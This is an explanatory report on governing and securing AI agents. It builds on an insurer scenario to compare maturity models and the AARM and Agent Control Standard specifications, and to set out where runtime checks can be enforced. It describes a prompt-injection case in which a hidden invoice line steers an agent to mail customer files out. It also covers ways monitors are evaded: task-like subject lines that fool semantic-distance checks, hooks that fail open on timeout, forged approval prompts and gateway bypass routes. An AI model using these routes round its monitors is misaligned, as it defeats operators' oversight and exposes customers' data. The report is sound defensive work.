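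SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, has a broader model with five stages and three pillars: protecting AI, using it and governing it. It scores organisations on the evidence they can produce. If the insurer's policy requires approval for large refunds but nobody can produce the approval records, the insurer could claim OWASP's Level 2 and still score badly on the SANS model. SANS holds that a 30-person company with a proven Stage 2 is more secure than an enterprise that claims Stage 3 without documents. That is a little overstated, since an undocumented control can still work, but an outsider cannot tell whether it does.

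SANS also says the right target stage depends on a firm's industry, regulation, tolerance for risk and pattern of AI use. Borah advises against averaging governance across agents' and employees' accounts, because good controls on employees can hide the absence of controls on agents.

### How far to trust a score

Firms usually assign their own maturity scores. In *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, Saleme imagines two organisations in the same cell at OWASP's Level 3, although one relies on the word of its internal testers and the other has had an independent assessment with published, reproducible evidence. Saleme proposes adding the type of evidence as a third axis, using five classes of evidence borrowed from an evaluation of payment systems for agents.

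Suppose Agent A's refunds have a $500 approval limit. The vendor's manual describing that limit would be E1, documentation. If a tester requested $600 and the interface refused, that would be E2, an observation at the input. Payment records showing that no money moved would be E3, an observation at settlement. E4 adds repeated attacks, and E5 adds checks that separate contexts stay isolated. A claim may be no stronger than its evidence, so a refusal at the input doesn't prove that the platform enforces the limit. The evidence classes are a sensible addition, and the insurer can use them without waiting for OWASP by writing the class next to each control it counts towards its level.

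Surveys give some reason to suspect that companies score themselves generously. TechTarget's *How agentic AI governance tackles data, security challenges* reports that 21% of 3,235 respondents told Deloitte in August and September 2025 that their company had a mature governance model for agents. TechTarget's *Agentic governance must go beyond traditional IT practice* describes a survey of 206 organisations by R Systems and Everest Group, in which only 7% had policies specific to agents. The second survey focused on mid-sized firms, so the gap may partly reflect who answered. Still, a firm without such policies seems unlikely to reach even Level 2.

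A score also leaves out any agent the firm doesn't know about. OWASP wants firms to find their shadow AI before trying to govern it. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* reports that firms most often found unexpected agents in places like internal scripting environments and language model platforms. The insurer could begin with the scripts its claims department wrote to save time. Some firms let agents work freely and step in only when one exceeds its limits. This fails if nobody has written down the agent's limits. An inventory of agents also goes out of date quickly. VPNCentral reports that seven of the 53 open-source agent projects in OWASP's April 2026 survey released new versions at least daily.

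Nobody seems to have shown yet that firms at higher maturity levels suffer fewer incidents. The nearest evidence is a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Google Cloud. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) describes the survey as showing a clear link between mature governance and better performance in AI adoption and security. Google Cloud's *The State of AI Security & Governance* (2025) reports that organisations with formal governance were twice as likely to adopt agents and three times as likely to train staff on AI security tools. Neither figure measures incidents. A firm with more money for AI might well set up formal governance, adopt agents and train its staff, and a firm that runs more agents has more that can go wrong.

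Several publishers of maturity models also sell products a firm would need to reach the higher stages. Okta, which sells identity software, publishes the four-stage *Agentic AI Blueprint Maturity Model*. Readers must give their contact details to download it, and the page ends with an offer of a free trial. Token Security, another vendor, includes a phased maturity model in its *New AI Security Guide to Secure Agentic AI*. Borah works for Akto, which sells agent security. Fogel co-wrote OWASP's model, as did the chief executive of HiveTrace, another security vendor, according to Zenity's *Inside the OWASP State of Agentic Security & Governance*. These people may know the subject best, but a buyer should check whether a model offers any way to improve that costs nothing. OWASP's does, because a firm can improve by taking permissions away.

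OWASP justifies the model more by its usefulness than by its ability to predict. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads its agentic security work, says that large, frequently updated volumes of guidance put a "cognitive tax" on busy teams. He recommends that they find their most advanced agents, start with the riskiest work, and decide whether to invest in controls or constrain the agent. CyberMaterial's *OWASP Launches Agentic Research Council* reports that he wanted firms to use the recommendations immediately instead of waiting for formal standards bodies. Refusing to deploy anything also carries a risk, because staff may then use AI in secret.

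This argument holds even if the levels are imprecise. Whether the insurer is at a weak Level 2 or a strong Level 1, Agent B should be dealt with first because it has a broad database credential and can send mail freely. The insurer can restrict Agent B to drafts this month and decide about the enforcement product after seeing what the vendors can prove.

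## What a conformance specification demands: the nine AARM requirements

When the insurer compares enforcement products for Agent B, it will need firmer criteria than the vendors' feature lists. Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) is probably the fullest specification for such products so far. Its nine requirements, R1 to R9, define what a product must do and let vendors choose how to do it. The paper that introduced AARM gives a test for each requirement.

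Errico published the paper in February 2026 as an independent researcher. In *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance*, Errico (2026) explains that the name came out of product research at Vanta, which sells compliance software and so has some commercial interest in new compliance requirements. Vanta gave the specification to the Cloud Security Alliance on 30 April 2026, and Errico now co-chairs its working group there with three others. One of them is Chris Hughes, who founded Resilient Cyber, the newsletter whose article on AARM used the wrong OWASP labels.

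### Four classes of action

AARM sorts actions by how much the answer should depend on what has happened earlier in the session.

| Class | Answer without context | What context can change | Example for Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Refuse | Nothing | Deleting the claims database |
| Context-dependent deny | Allow | Refuse if the action doesn't fit the request | Mailing an outsider just after reading many claimants' bank details |
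| Context-dependent allow | Refuse | Allow, or ask a person, if the action clearly fits the request | Deleting test claims that a handler asked it to delete |
| Context-dependent defer | Either | Wait if information is missing or contradictory | Mailing an address when the product can't tell whose it is |

Most actions should raise no concerns and follow the ordinary rule. A forbidden action stays forbidden whatever reason is given for it, so an attacker gains nothing by writing that the chief executive urgently needs the database deleted.

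The insurer should be most careful with context-dependent allow, where the product allows an action it would otherwise refuse, based on its inference of what the user asked for. An attacker who can influence that inference can get the action allowed. Errico lets the product either allow such an action directly or ask a person, depending on its confidence. For deletions and payments, the insurer could require the product to always ask a person.

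### One e-mail, from interception to receipt

Suppose a handler has asked for the weekly storm summary and one of the claims contains an invoice with a hidden line. Agent B tries to mail a customer file to the address in that line.

1. Agent B queries the claims database. The enforcement product intercepts the query, allows it, and notes in its record of the session that Agent B has read personal data. The record already holds the handler's request.
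2. Agent B calls the mail tool. The product holds the call and puts it into a standard form: the tool, the operation, the address and text, the identities involved, the session so far, and the time.
3. The product compares the call with its policies. One of Errico's sample policies applies if the tool is e-mail, the recipient is outside the company's own domains, and the session has touched personal data. All three conditions hold, so the decision is to deny.
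4. The call never reaches the mail server. The product writes a receipt and signs it.

The sample policy works here, but it is too broad for this insurer because it would block all the letters Agent B writes to claimants every day after reading their files. Requirement R-b from the second section is narrower, since it restricts outgoing mail only after Agent B has read more than one claimant's records. To enforce R-b, the product has to track how many people's records Agent B has accessed in the session. Errico describes the session record as including the people and accounts that come up, but the conformance requirement doesn't mention them. The insurer should ask each vendor to write R-b in the product's own policy language during the demonstration.

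"Deny" is one of five decisions that an AARM product must be able to make. The same mail could get any of the others:

- **Allow:** the mail goes out unchanged, for example because the recipient is the team leader.
- **Modify:** the product removes the customer file and sends the rest.
- **Step up:** the mail waits until a person approves it.
- **Defer:** the mail waits for missing information, such as a record of who owns the address.

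Step-ups and deferrals are easy to confuse. A step-up always needs a person's decision, but software may be able to resolve a deferral by looking something up.

Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts, so that the reviewer saw one action and the system carried out another. The approval screen should therefore show the address and attachment from the intercepted call, not Agent B's description of them.

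The receipt contains the call, the session's context at that moment, the identities and their privileges, the decision with the matching policy and reason, any approval or deferral, and the outcome. The product signs it with a private key, using Ed25519, ECDSA P-256 or RSA with a key of at least 2048 bits. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature offline.

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the receipt since the product signed it, but not that every e-mail has a receipt. If someone deletes a whole receipt, the remaining ones are still valid. Errico recommends but doesn't require chaining the entries of the session record so that tampering shows, and lists chained storage for receipts as a direction for research. The insurer can check for gaps by comparing the receipts with the mail server's log.

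### The nine requirements and their tests

R1 to R6 make up AARM Core. They use MUST, and a product has to meet all six before its vendor may call it AARM-compliant. AARM Extended adds R7 to R9, which use SHOULD, so a vendor may leave them out with a documented reason.

| Requirement | Test in the paper | What the insurer should ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Interception before execution | Set a policy that denies an action, submit the action, and check that nothing happens except a receipt. Check that a deferred action also has no effect | The same test with the policy service switched off |
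| R2 Context accumulation | Run several actions and check that the earlier ones inform each decision | How the product labels claims records, including ones with foreign bank accounts |
| R3 Policy evaluation with intent alignment | Set a policy for each class of action and check the results | R-b in the product's own policy language |
| R4 Five decisions | Set policies that produce each decision and check that the product carries them out | What happens when an approver doesn't answer |
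| R5 Tamper-evident receipts | Produce receipts for allowed, denied, deferred and stepped-up actions, then check the fields and signatures | A month of receipts to compare with the mail server's log |
| R6 Identity binding | Submit actions from different people and sessions and check who appears on the receipts | Receipts from two handlers using Agent B at once |
| R7 Semantic distance | Set a threshold, run actions that stray from the request, and check that the product reacts, including to gradual drift | The distances for a month of ordinary work |
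| R8 Telemetry export | Export events to a security log system and check their format | Events arriving in the insurer's own system within seconds |
| R9 Least privilege | Submit a read and check that the credential issued for it cannot write | An attempt to read a second claimant's file with that credential |

R1 forbids any mode in which actions skip the policy check. This fits the insurer's requirement R-c, that mail waits when the checking component fails. But the R1 test doesn't include switching off any component to see whether actions are held. The paper is also inconsistent on this point, because its description of products built into the agent's own code permits a setting that lets tool calls through when the product is down and only recommends against using it.

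Under R2, a product can determine how sensitive data is from labels on the source, from patterns such as the format of an account number, or from rules that assign a sensitivity level to each tool. If none of these methods determines the sensitivity, the product must treat the data as highly sensitive. That is a good default, but it's unclear whether it applies when a pattern search finds nothing. Some vendors might instead take that result to mean the data isn't sensitive.

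R2 also covers only a single session, so it has the same weakness as R-b if Agent B keeps data in memory between sessions. The default of treating unlabelled data as sensitive would help if the product applies it to data Agent B loads from memory, so the insurer should add that condition to its own requirement.

The phrase "intent alignment" in R3 may require much less of a product than understanding what the handler wanted. Errico presents the sample policy on outgoing mail as an example of a context-dependent denial, yet it checks only the recipient and what Agent B has read, not the handler's request. This isn't a reason to avoid such policies, since a fixed rule about the order of actions is easier to test than a judgement about purpose.

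R3 also requires a product to defer an action if a policy depends on information that the session doesn't contain yet, if two policies of equal priority disagree, or if the product calculates a confidence score and the score is too low. For example, if one policy lets Agent B email garages and another of the same priority blocks emails with attachments, the product would defer an email sending a photo to a garage.

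R4 requires the product to refuse a deferred action by default if it times out. For approval requests that time out, the paper only recommends refusal, so the insurer should check that setting. Any action that needs the output of a deferred one must also wait, while unrelated actions should continue. If too many actions are waiting, the product must deny further ones. A badly written policy could therefore halt Agent B even though the product conforms.

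R6 requires receipts to identify the person behind a request, the service account, the agent, the session and the privileges each identity held. This would help with the procurement fraud that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe, where the log showed only a trusted agent's name. When a product can't verify an identity, R6 allows it either to deny the action or to flag the action and let it through. The insurer would probably prefer a product that denies it.

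Although R9 belongs to the optional level, it matters to this insurer because Agent B still has a credential that covers every claim. A Core product could leave that credential unchanged. Even an Extended product might issue a read-only credential for the whole database, which would pass the test in the paper but still let Agent B read everyone's bank details. To get R-a, the insurer has to ask for credentials limited to one claimant's records, whichever level the vendor claims.

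### Semantic distance

R7 is an attempt to measure how far an agent has strayed from its task. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If r₀ is the original request and aₙ is the current action, the distance is:

d(r₀, aₙ) = 1 − cosine(embed(r₀), embed(aₙ))

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the handler's request for a storm summary has the embedding (4, 3), and mailing the summary to the team leader has (3, 4). Each list has length 5, so:

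cosine = (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) ÷ (5 × 5) = 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96

The distance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. If Agent B instead tried to reset a colleague's password, an action with the embedding (−3, 4), the cosine would be (−12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0 and the distance would be 1.

Suppose that Agent B mails the claims files to a stranger under the subject "Storm claims summary". The wording is close to the request, so the embedding might be (4, 4). The cosine is then 28 ÷ (5 × 5.66) = 0.99, and the distance is 0.01, which is lower than the honest mail's. The difference between the two mails is the address, which may hardly affect the result because embeddings mostly capture what a text is about. An attacker who writes the hidden line can also choose a subject that suits the task.

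The measure has another problem for Agent A, because the attacker may be the person making the request. If a policyholder lies about a cancelled policy to get a refund, issuing the refund matches the request almost perfectly.

A high distance doesn't prove harm either. To finish the storm summary, Agent B might have to convert a foreign repair bill into local currency, which has little to do with storms. Errico sets no universal threshold and tells implementers to find one by testing on known good and bad sequences. In one of the paper's examples, an agent asked to summarise sales for the leadership tries to email customer data to an outside partner, and the distance is 0.72. A product with a threshold of 0.6 would react to that email and one set at 0.8 would not, but both could meet R7.

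The measure seems more useful where there is no attacker. Errico describes an agent that helps someone prepare for a client meeting. It looks up the client, reads the client's e-mails, finds a mention of competitors' prices, searches for more about competitors, and eventually opens confidential strategy documents. Each step follows plausibly from the one before, but the distance from the original request should grow. A product that tracks the whole sequence could stop the agent before the last step.

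R7 also slows the agent down. The paper estimates that a fixed rule can run in under a millisecond, while computing an embedding may add tens to hundreds of milliseconds to every action. At 100 milliseconds each, 300 tool calls would take an extra 30 seconds. That delay hardly matters for a weekly summary, but it might for Agent A, which has a customer waiting.

Errico leaves open whether anyone can build a reliable classifier of intent, or whether some attacks will always look the same as legitimate work. If some always will, a better embedding model won't tell them apart.

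### What a product can pass without doing

The paper's tests mostly check that functions exist. A tester writes a policy, submits an action that matches it, and checks whether the product enforces the policy. None of the tests sets a minimum detection rate, a maximum false alarm rate, or a strength of attack the product must withstand.

Suppose two vendors both claim AARM Core. The first product finds bank details by looking for the format of domestic account numbers. The second treats everything in the database's bank-details column as sensitive. Both will pass R2 if the tester uses only a domestic account number. But if 150 of every 1,000 claimants have foreign accounts, the first product could miss all 150, so the policy on outgoing mail wouldn't apply when Agent B read those account numbers.

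The same goes for false alarms. If Agent B sends 400 ordinary e-mails a day, a product that wrongly blocks one in 20 stops 20 a day, while a product that wrongly blocks one in 2,000 stops one every five days. Both products can conform, but handlers would soon ask the insurer to switch the first off. None of the nine requirements covers the insurer's requirement R-d, that ordinary summaries still arrive.

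Conformance also depends on which actions reach the product. Airia (2026), a vendor, announced in August that AARM conformance certifies that its gateway intercepts every agent-initiated action before execution. According to Errico, a gateway in front of MCP servers doesn't see direct web requests, raw database connections or shell commands. So the insurer should read "every action" as every action it routes through the gateway, and ask the vendor to list the routes the gateway doesn't cover.

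According to its own paper, AARM doesn't fully prevent memory poisoning and only partly addresses three of its eleven threats: malicious instructions that spread between agents, leaks through logs and error messages, and attackers who alter the files or records an agent relies on. Tracking data through the model is also unsolved, because Agent B could paraphrase a claims file so thoroughly that no product recognises it.

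Performance figures may come later, since the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* lists benchmarks among the things its members are helping to shape. For now, the insurer can use claims of conformance to help draw up a shortlist, but not to judge which product on it stops more attacks.

### The paper and the website differ

AARM's requirements exist in several wordings. Some requirements in version 1.0, published on the project's website, differ in substance from those in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (Errico, 2026).

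| Requirement | Paper | Website |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Forbids any mode that skips the policy check | Says that no action may bypass the product |
| R2 | Earlier actions, the sensitivity of data, and the original request when available | Stated intent, earlier actions and the conversation |
| R3 | Four classes of action, with set triggers for deferral | No policy may judge an action without considering intent |
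| R5 | Receipts include identities, approvals and the outcome | Receipts include at least the action, decision, time and policy context |
| R6 | Person, service account, agent, session and privileges | Agent only |
| R8 | A documented custom format is enough | A proprietary format alone is not enough |
| R9 | Support for narrow, short-lived credentials | Credentials limited to what each action needs |

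Neither version is stricter on every requirement. The website's R3 might rule out the paper's sample policy on outgoing mail, since that policy doesn't take the handler's request into account. But the website's R2 doesn't mention data sensitivity, which the sample policy needs in order to work. Under the website's R5 and R6, a receipt could show that the product allowed Agent B's mail without showing which handler had asked for it or whether it was sent.

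The threat lists differ too. The website says a conforming product must address all eleven threats, including three that the paper calls only partly addressed. The paper uses "side-channel leakage" for data that escapes through logs and error messages, while the website uses the term for information an outsider infers from an agent's timing and behaviour, so a vendor could address one and ignore the other.

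AARM's *Conformance Requirements* is shorter still, with one or two sentences for each requirement. The project's code repository also has a shorter version, which explains three classes of action although its own R3 lists four. If the insurer's contract says only "AARM-compliant", the vendor can pick whichever wording suits it. The contract should name the document, version and date, and quote any requirement the insurer particularly depends on. The insurer would want the paper's wording for R2, R5 and R6, and the website's for R8.

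Version 1.0 seems to be current. According to the website, a version 2.0 is planned that will cover coordination between agents and supervision of long tasks. In November 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance described the specification as still under development and named no newer version. The alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), which was open for public comment until 10 July, maps AARM's components to the alliance's other frameworks and isn't a new edition of the requirements.

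### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

Errico acknowledges that AARM has no protocol for exchanging messages between an agent platform and a security product. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) mostly covers that exchange. Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, dates its first public version, 0.1.0, to 27 May 2026. Fogel's employer, Pillar, helped found the project. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced on 2 September that it had received the standard as a donation.

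The standard relies on hooks, which are points where the software running an agent pauses and calls a separate program called a Guardian Agent. Before Agent B sends an email, for instance, the hook would pass the tool, the address, the identity and the earlier steps to the Guardian. The Guardian then returns allow, deny, modify, ask or defer. These match AARM's five decisions, with "ask" in place of "step up".

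This could be most useful for Agent A. If its vendor's platform offered these hooks, the insurer could connect a Guardian of its own choice and apply its own refund rules. The insurer could therefore use the two specifications together, asking Agent A's vendor for ACS hooks and the security vendor for a Guardian that behaves as AARM requires.

A draft of the conformance text for version 0.1.0 of the Agent Control Standard has a compulsory core and several optional profiles. The core requires hooks for the start and end of a session, the user's message or another trigger, each tool call and its result, and the agent's response. It also requires a chained record of the session. It doesn't require cryptographic signatures, and it makes a record of the user's intent optional, so a product could meet this core and still fall well short of AARM Core.

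The core's chained record also gives limited protection against tampering, because it has to cover information about each step but not necessarily the content of the request. Someone might change the recorded address of Agent B's e-mail without breaking the chain. The Audit profile closes this gap by adding a fingerprint of the content, and the Crypto profile adds signatures. For something close to AARM's signed receipts, the insurer would need the core and both profiles. The draft also says that AARM-style enforcement needs the Provenance profile, which records where each piece of data came from.

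Agents declare their profiles at the start of a session, and a Guardian may refuse to work with an agent that lacks a profile the Guardian requires. The insurer could use this to exclude an agent that doesn't declare the Audit profile. But the declaration is only a claim by the agent's own software. Like AARM, the profiles also set no detection rates.

The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is at an early stage, and 0.1.0 seems to be the latest version. On the project's roadmap, a sample Guardian comes in version 1, while changes to MCP itself to support denying and modifying actions come only in version 3. Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification, also called ACS, which defines a portable file of policy settings, so a vendor that advertises "ACS support" could mean either one.

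## Where in the system to enforce the rules

Errico describes four places to put an enforcement product: a gateway between the agent and its tools, the agent's own code, the operating system, and a hook that the vendor of a hosted agent supplies. The choice depends mostly on which parts of the system the buyer controls.

| Enforcement point | What it sees | What gets past it | If it fails | What the buyer must control |
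|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Tool calls and results, with each tool's definition | Direct web requests, raw database connections, local files, shell commands | Tool calls fail | The network between agent and tools |
| Code inside the agent | Tool calls, plus the user's request, the conversation and the agent's memory | Tools that nobody connected to the checking code | Depends on a setting | The agent's code |
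| Kernel monitoring | Low-level operations, such as opening a file or connecting to an address | Attacks on the kernel itself, and anything on another machine | Errico doesn't say | The host machine |
| Vendor hook | Whatever the vendor passes on | Any action for which the vendor doesn't call the hook | Depends on the vendor | Only the policy |

For Agent B, the gateway would be an MCP server. The insurer changes the address Agent B connects to so that it points to the gateway, which forwards permitted calls to the real MCP servers. The gateway receives the handler's request only if the insurer's software sends it when the session starts. The insurer also has to block other routes with a firewall, or Agent B could connect to the mail server directly.

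Google offers a gateway for agents that run on its cloud. The gateway checks an agent's identity and permissions before letting it call a particular tool, according to Google's *Governing agentic workloads with Agent Gateway on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. Customers can add a content filter, which Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Agent Gateway* says can either block violations or log them without stopping them.

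Code inside the agent usually wraps each tool function so that a check runs before the function does. Checks placed here have access to the most information, so they suit rules that depend on the handler's request or on what Agent B remembers. But if a programmer adds a tool and forgets the wrapper, that tool runs unchecked, and nobody may notice.

### Why kernel monitoring can't judge intent

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and programs have to go through it to open a file or use the network. eBPF is a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. An agent's code ends up using the same few kernel operations however it is written, so eBPF monitoring is the hardest of the four to bypass.

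The kernel has very little information about what those operations mean. It detects a program connecting to the mail server and sending encrypted data, whether Agent B is mailing the storm summary to the team leader or bank details to a stranger.

Some products read the data before it is encrypted. AI Agent Assembly, an open-source project, does this by attaching probes to the libraries that programs use to encrypt their traffic. This makes enforcement somewhat easier to bypass, because a program with its own encryption code would avoid the probes. The product would still have to determine what the handler wanted and whose records Agent B had read.

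Kernel monitoring can enforce rules on forbidden actions, such as a ban on connecting to a known malicious address. AARM's other three special classes of action depend on the session's context, which the kernel lacks, so the specification bars vendors from claiming conformance on kernel monitoring alone. If a vendor's product is a program installed on the host, the insurer should ask where the session context comes from.

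Kernel monitoring also limits which machines buyers can use. The eBPF tool from OpenTelemetry, an open-source monitoring project, requires Linux 5.8 or later, except on some Red Hat-type systems.

### Choosing by what the buyer controls

Errico's advice comes down to a short rule:

| The buyer controls | Enforcement points it can use |
|---|---|
| Host, code and network | Gateway, code inside the agent, kernel monitoring |
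| Code and network | Gateway, code inside the agent |
| Network only | Gateway |
| None of these | Vendor hook, plus checks in the buyer's own systems |

A buyer that can choose between a gateway and code inside the agent should base the choice on its own requirements. A gateway is enough for rules about recipients and records, because checking them requires only the tool calls. Checking whether an action fits the conversation requires access to the conversation, so a gateway that receives only tool calls can't do it. Kernel monitoring can supplement either option.

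The insurer controls everything around Agent B. In Errico's example for such a firm, code inside the agent is the main layer, with a gateway second and kernel monitoring as a backstop. The insurer has good reason to start with the gateway instead, because its requirement R-b depends on whose records Agent B has read and where it sends mail, and both appear in the tool calls. Its design could have four layers:

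1. **Database permissions.** While Agent B handles a claimant's document, its credential opens only that claimant's records. The weekly storm summary uses a second credential that covers many claims but no bank details.
2. **Gateway.** It applies R-b to outgoing mail and holds the mail if the policy service is down.
3. **Firewall.** Agent B's machine can connect only to the gateway and to the provider of the language model.
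4. **Kernel monitoring.** It stops Agent B's program from starting a command shell, which Agent B never needs.

In the invoice attack, the database blocks access to other claimants' bank details. If someone has mistakenly given Agent B too broad a credential, the gateway detects that the agent has read many claimants' records and blocks the e-mail. If Agent B tries to upload the details to a website instead, the firewall drops the connection. The insurer could later add code inside the agent, mainly to send the gateway the handler's request and the origin of remembered data.

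AI Agent Assembly uses one policy engine and one log for its three layers (code, network proxy and kernel). This makes the system easier to run and keeps the rules consistent, but a badly written rule then fails in every layer. The insurer should keep the database permissions separate so that they still apply when the gateway's policy is wrong.

### Least privilege as a design choice

The database permissions provide most of the protection in this design, although they aren't specific to AI. Errico describes a related limit of AARM, that even perfect checks on context fail if the agent's identity has too much access.

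AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends fixed controls outside the agent, which it calls a security box, to limit the tools, operations and data the agent can reach. Manipulating the model doesn't change those controls. Research cited by Resilient Cyber offers some evidence that outside controls help. Agents in that research complied with policy 48% of the time on their own and 93% with an external monitor. The models tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are no longer current, and newer ones may do better without a monitor.

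The insurer can apply the same idea to passwords. If the gateway holds the mail server password and adds it to each permitted call, Agent B never has the password. Even if Agent B found a way around the gateway, it couldn't log in to the mail server.

### What a usable hook needs

For Agent A, the insurer depends on a hook like those in the Agent Control Standard, through which the vendor's software submits each planned action to a policy service that the customer chooses. Errico lists what the vendor has to provide:

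- The hook runs before the action, and the action waits for the answer. A hook that reports a refund while the payment is already under way is only an alarm.
- The vendor's software carries out the answer, including a refusal, a change to the action or a pause for approval.
- The hook passes on at least the tool, the operation, the values, the user's identity and the session. Rules about sequences of actions need more, such as earlier calls and the data they returned.
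- The customer can choose to refuse actions when the policy service is slow or down.
- The customer can get a record of each decision.

Even if a hook meets all five conditions, the customer still has to trust the vendor to call it every time. The insurer can test the actions it knows about, but it can't inspect the vendor's code to find others.

### What the platforms offer

Suppose Agent A runs on Microsoft Copilot Studio, a platform for building business agents. Before each tool call, the platform's hook, called external threat detection, sends a policy service the user's message, recent chat, earlier tool outputs, the agent's stated reason for the call and the values it plans to use. In an example from Microsoft's developer documentation, the service blocks an e-mail because the Bcc field contains an outside address. Customers can write their own policy service or use a security product,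 such as the Defender checks that Microsoft (2026) describes.

The hook has two serious limits. It accepts only "allow" or "block", so it can't hold a large refund until an employee approves it. And if the policy service doesn't answer within one second, the agent goes ahead without the check. If Agent A issues 4,000 refunds a month and the service is late for 0.5% of them, 20 refunds a month go unchecked, and an attacker who could overload the service might get many more.

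Microsoft's setup instructions include a "Block the query" option for errors and late answers. But a note on the same page says that the agent proceeds after one second without a decision, and the developer documentation says the same. The insurer can find out whether the option works for late answers by making its test service wait two seconds and checking whether a refund goes out.

Copilot Studio also doesn't call the hook for "classic" agents, which don't use its generative orchestration. Microsoft says customers can't customise which data the hook shares, and that outside providers may process it in another region. This could rule out some providers for an insurer whose policyholders mention illnesses in chat. The documentation labels the feature a preview, but a Microsoft notice reposted by itelio, an IT company, gave its general availability date as 10 December 2025, so the insurer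 should get the current status in writing.

Hooks are most common in coding agents. Speakeasy, which sells software built on hooks, lists Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and VS Code Copilot as examples. Anthropic's Claude Code also runs hooks in cloud sessions and when the main agent hands work to a subagent, and administrators can install hooks that users can't switch off. But if a hook crashes or times out, the action usually continues. For hooks that run a command or call a web address, Anthropic has added a setting, `onFailure: "block"`, that blocks the action instead. Hooks installed before this setting existed may still let the action continue.

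Anthropic's hosted product, Claude Managed Agents, takes a different approach. According to Anthropic's *Permission policies*, each built-in or MCP tool has one of three settings:

- `always_allow` runs the tool without asking.
- `always_ask` pauses until the customer's side allows or denies the call.
- `auto` lets Anthropic's server allow the call, deny it or ask.

The defaults differ. Built-in tools run without asking, while MCP tools ask first.

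With `always_ask`, the insurer's software could answer the requests according to its rules and pass only large refunds to an employee. That would work much like a hook that fails closed, since the session waits indefinitely for an answer. The `auto` setting is riskier for Agent A. The server treats user messages from the insurer's software as a sign of what the insurer wants, so a policyholder's text passed on as a user message could help get a refund allowed. Anthropic recommends `always_ask` for tools that an untrusted user shouldn't be able to run without review.

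A buyer can keep some control of the network even when the agent is hosted. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes self-hosted sandboxes, in which the agent's planning stays on Anthropic's servers but its tools run on the customer's machines. It also describes MCP tunnels, which connect the agent to MCP servers inside the customer's private network. The insurer could put its own gateway in front of those servers and use its own firewall, almost as it would for Agent B. When Anthropic announced these features, the sandboxes were in public beta and the tunnels were in research preview, an earlier stage. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's Agents SDK also gained local execution, but without this split between planning and tools.

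The insurer could also write the refund rules itself by connecting its own decision engine to Google's gateway. Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* explains how to make that connection.

Salesforce relies more on AI to supervise its Agentforce agents. The guardrails it describes include plain-language instructions and other language models that check for violations. These may catch problems that no fixed rule covers, but they can also misjudge a case, so the insurer shouldn't rely on them to enforce a refund limit. Salesforce also markets Agent Fabric as a way to govern other vendors' agents, but Futurum Group's *Salesforce Stakes Out Multi-Vendor Agent Control Plane* found that it fully governs only Agentforce agents.

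The platforms do not yet use the same kind of hook. AARTS, a proposal from the security company Gen Digital, joins AARM and the Agent Control Standard and has 19 hook points, including some for memory and plug-in loading. For now, an insurer that changes Agent A's vendor will probably have to rewrite at least the connection to its policy service.

### Enforcing at the insurer's own systems

If Agent A's vendor offers no usable hook, the insurer can still control the systems that Agent A calls. Suppose each refund goes through the insurer's payment API. The API could refuse any refund larger than the premium paid, send money only to the card used to pay the premium, and hold any refund above $500 for an employee to review. The insurer can enforce these rules without the vendor's help, and Agent A can't skip them because the API moves the money.

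The API must also know which policyholder is asking. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* warns that a customer-facing service agent runs its actions under the agent's identity, not the user's, so the code behind the action must check what the user may see or change. If the API accepted a policy number just because Agent A supplied it, one policyholder could get the agent to open another's account. The insurer's login system should confirm the person's identity to the API directly.

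Errico treats this as a fallback with partial coverage. The API doesn't receive the conversation, so it can't detect that a policyholder lied about a cancelled policy or stop Agent A from revealing something in chat. For refunds, though, a fixed limit in the API seems better than most hooks, and the insurer should have one even if the vendor's hook is good. If the vendor's own payment service issues the refunds, the insurer loses this fallback and would have to rely on the vendor's settings or leave refunds off.

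### Starting from autonomy instead

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* starts from what the agent is free to do, not from what the buyer controls. It rates agents on autonomy and on agency, AWS's term for the range of actions an agent may take. The matrix has four scopes:

| Scope | What the agent does | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 No agency | Reads information and follows fixed steps, but changes nothing | Agent A looks up a policy's renewal date |
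| 2 Prescribed agency | Proposes changes, and a person approves each one | Agent B writes drafts for a handler to send |
| 3 Supervised agency | Acts within set limits after a person starts the task | Agent A pays refunds up to $500 by itself |
| 4 Full agency | Starts tasks by itself and carries them out | Agent B writes to claimants whenever a document arrives |

For each scope, AWS lists controls under six headings, including identity, logging, and data and memory protection. At Scope 2, it suggests signed approvals that expire. At Scope 3, it adds live monitoring, a record of normal behaviour, and an automatic kill switch.

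AWS separates Scope 2 from Scope 3 by whether a person approves each action before it happens. An approval rule for refunds above $500 leaves Agent A in Scope 3, because the agent issues smaller refunds without approval. A vendor's statement that its agent has "human approval" isn't enough to determine its scope.

The scopes are less helpful as a measure of harm. AWS lets predefined conditions trigger Scope 4 agents, so the harmless storm summary might move to Scope 4 if a weekly timer, rather than a handler, started it. Agency and autonomy also rise together across the four scopes, although AWS points out that an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other.

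The insurer can use the matrix to identify which controls Agent A needs in Scope 3, then use Errico's rule to check whether it has anywhere to enforce them. If the vendor offers no way to stop Agent A quickly, the insurer should move the agent down to Scope 2 or 1.

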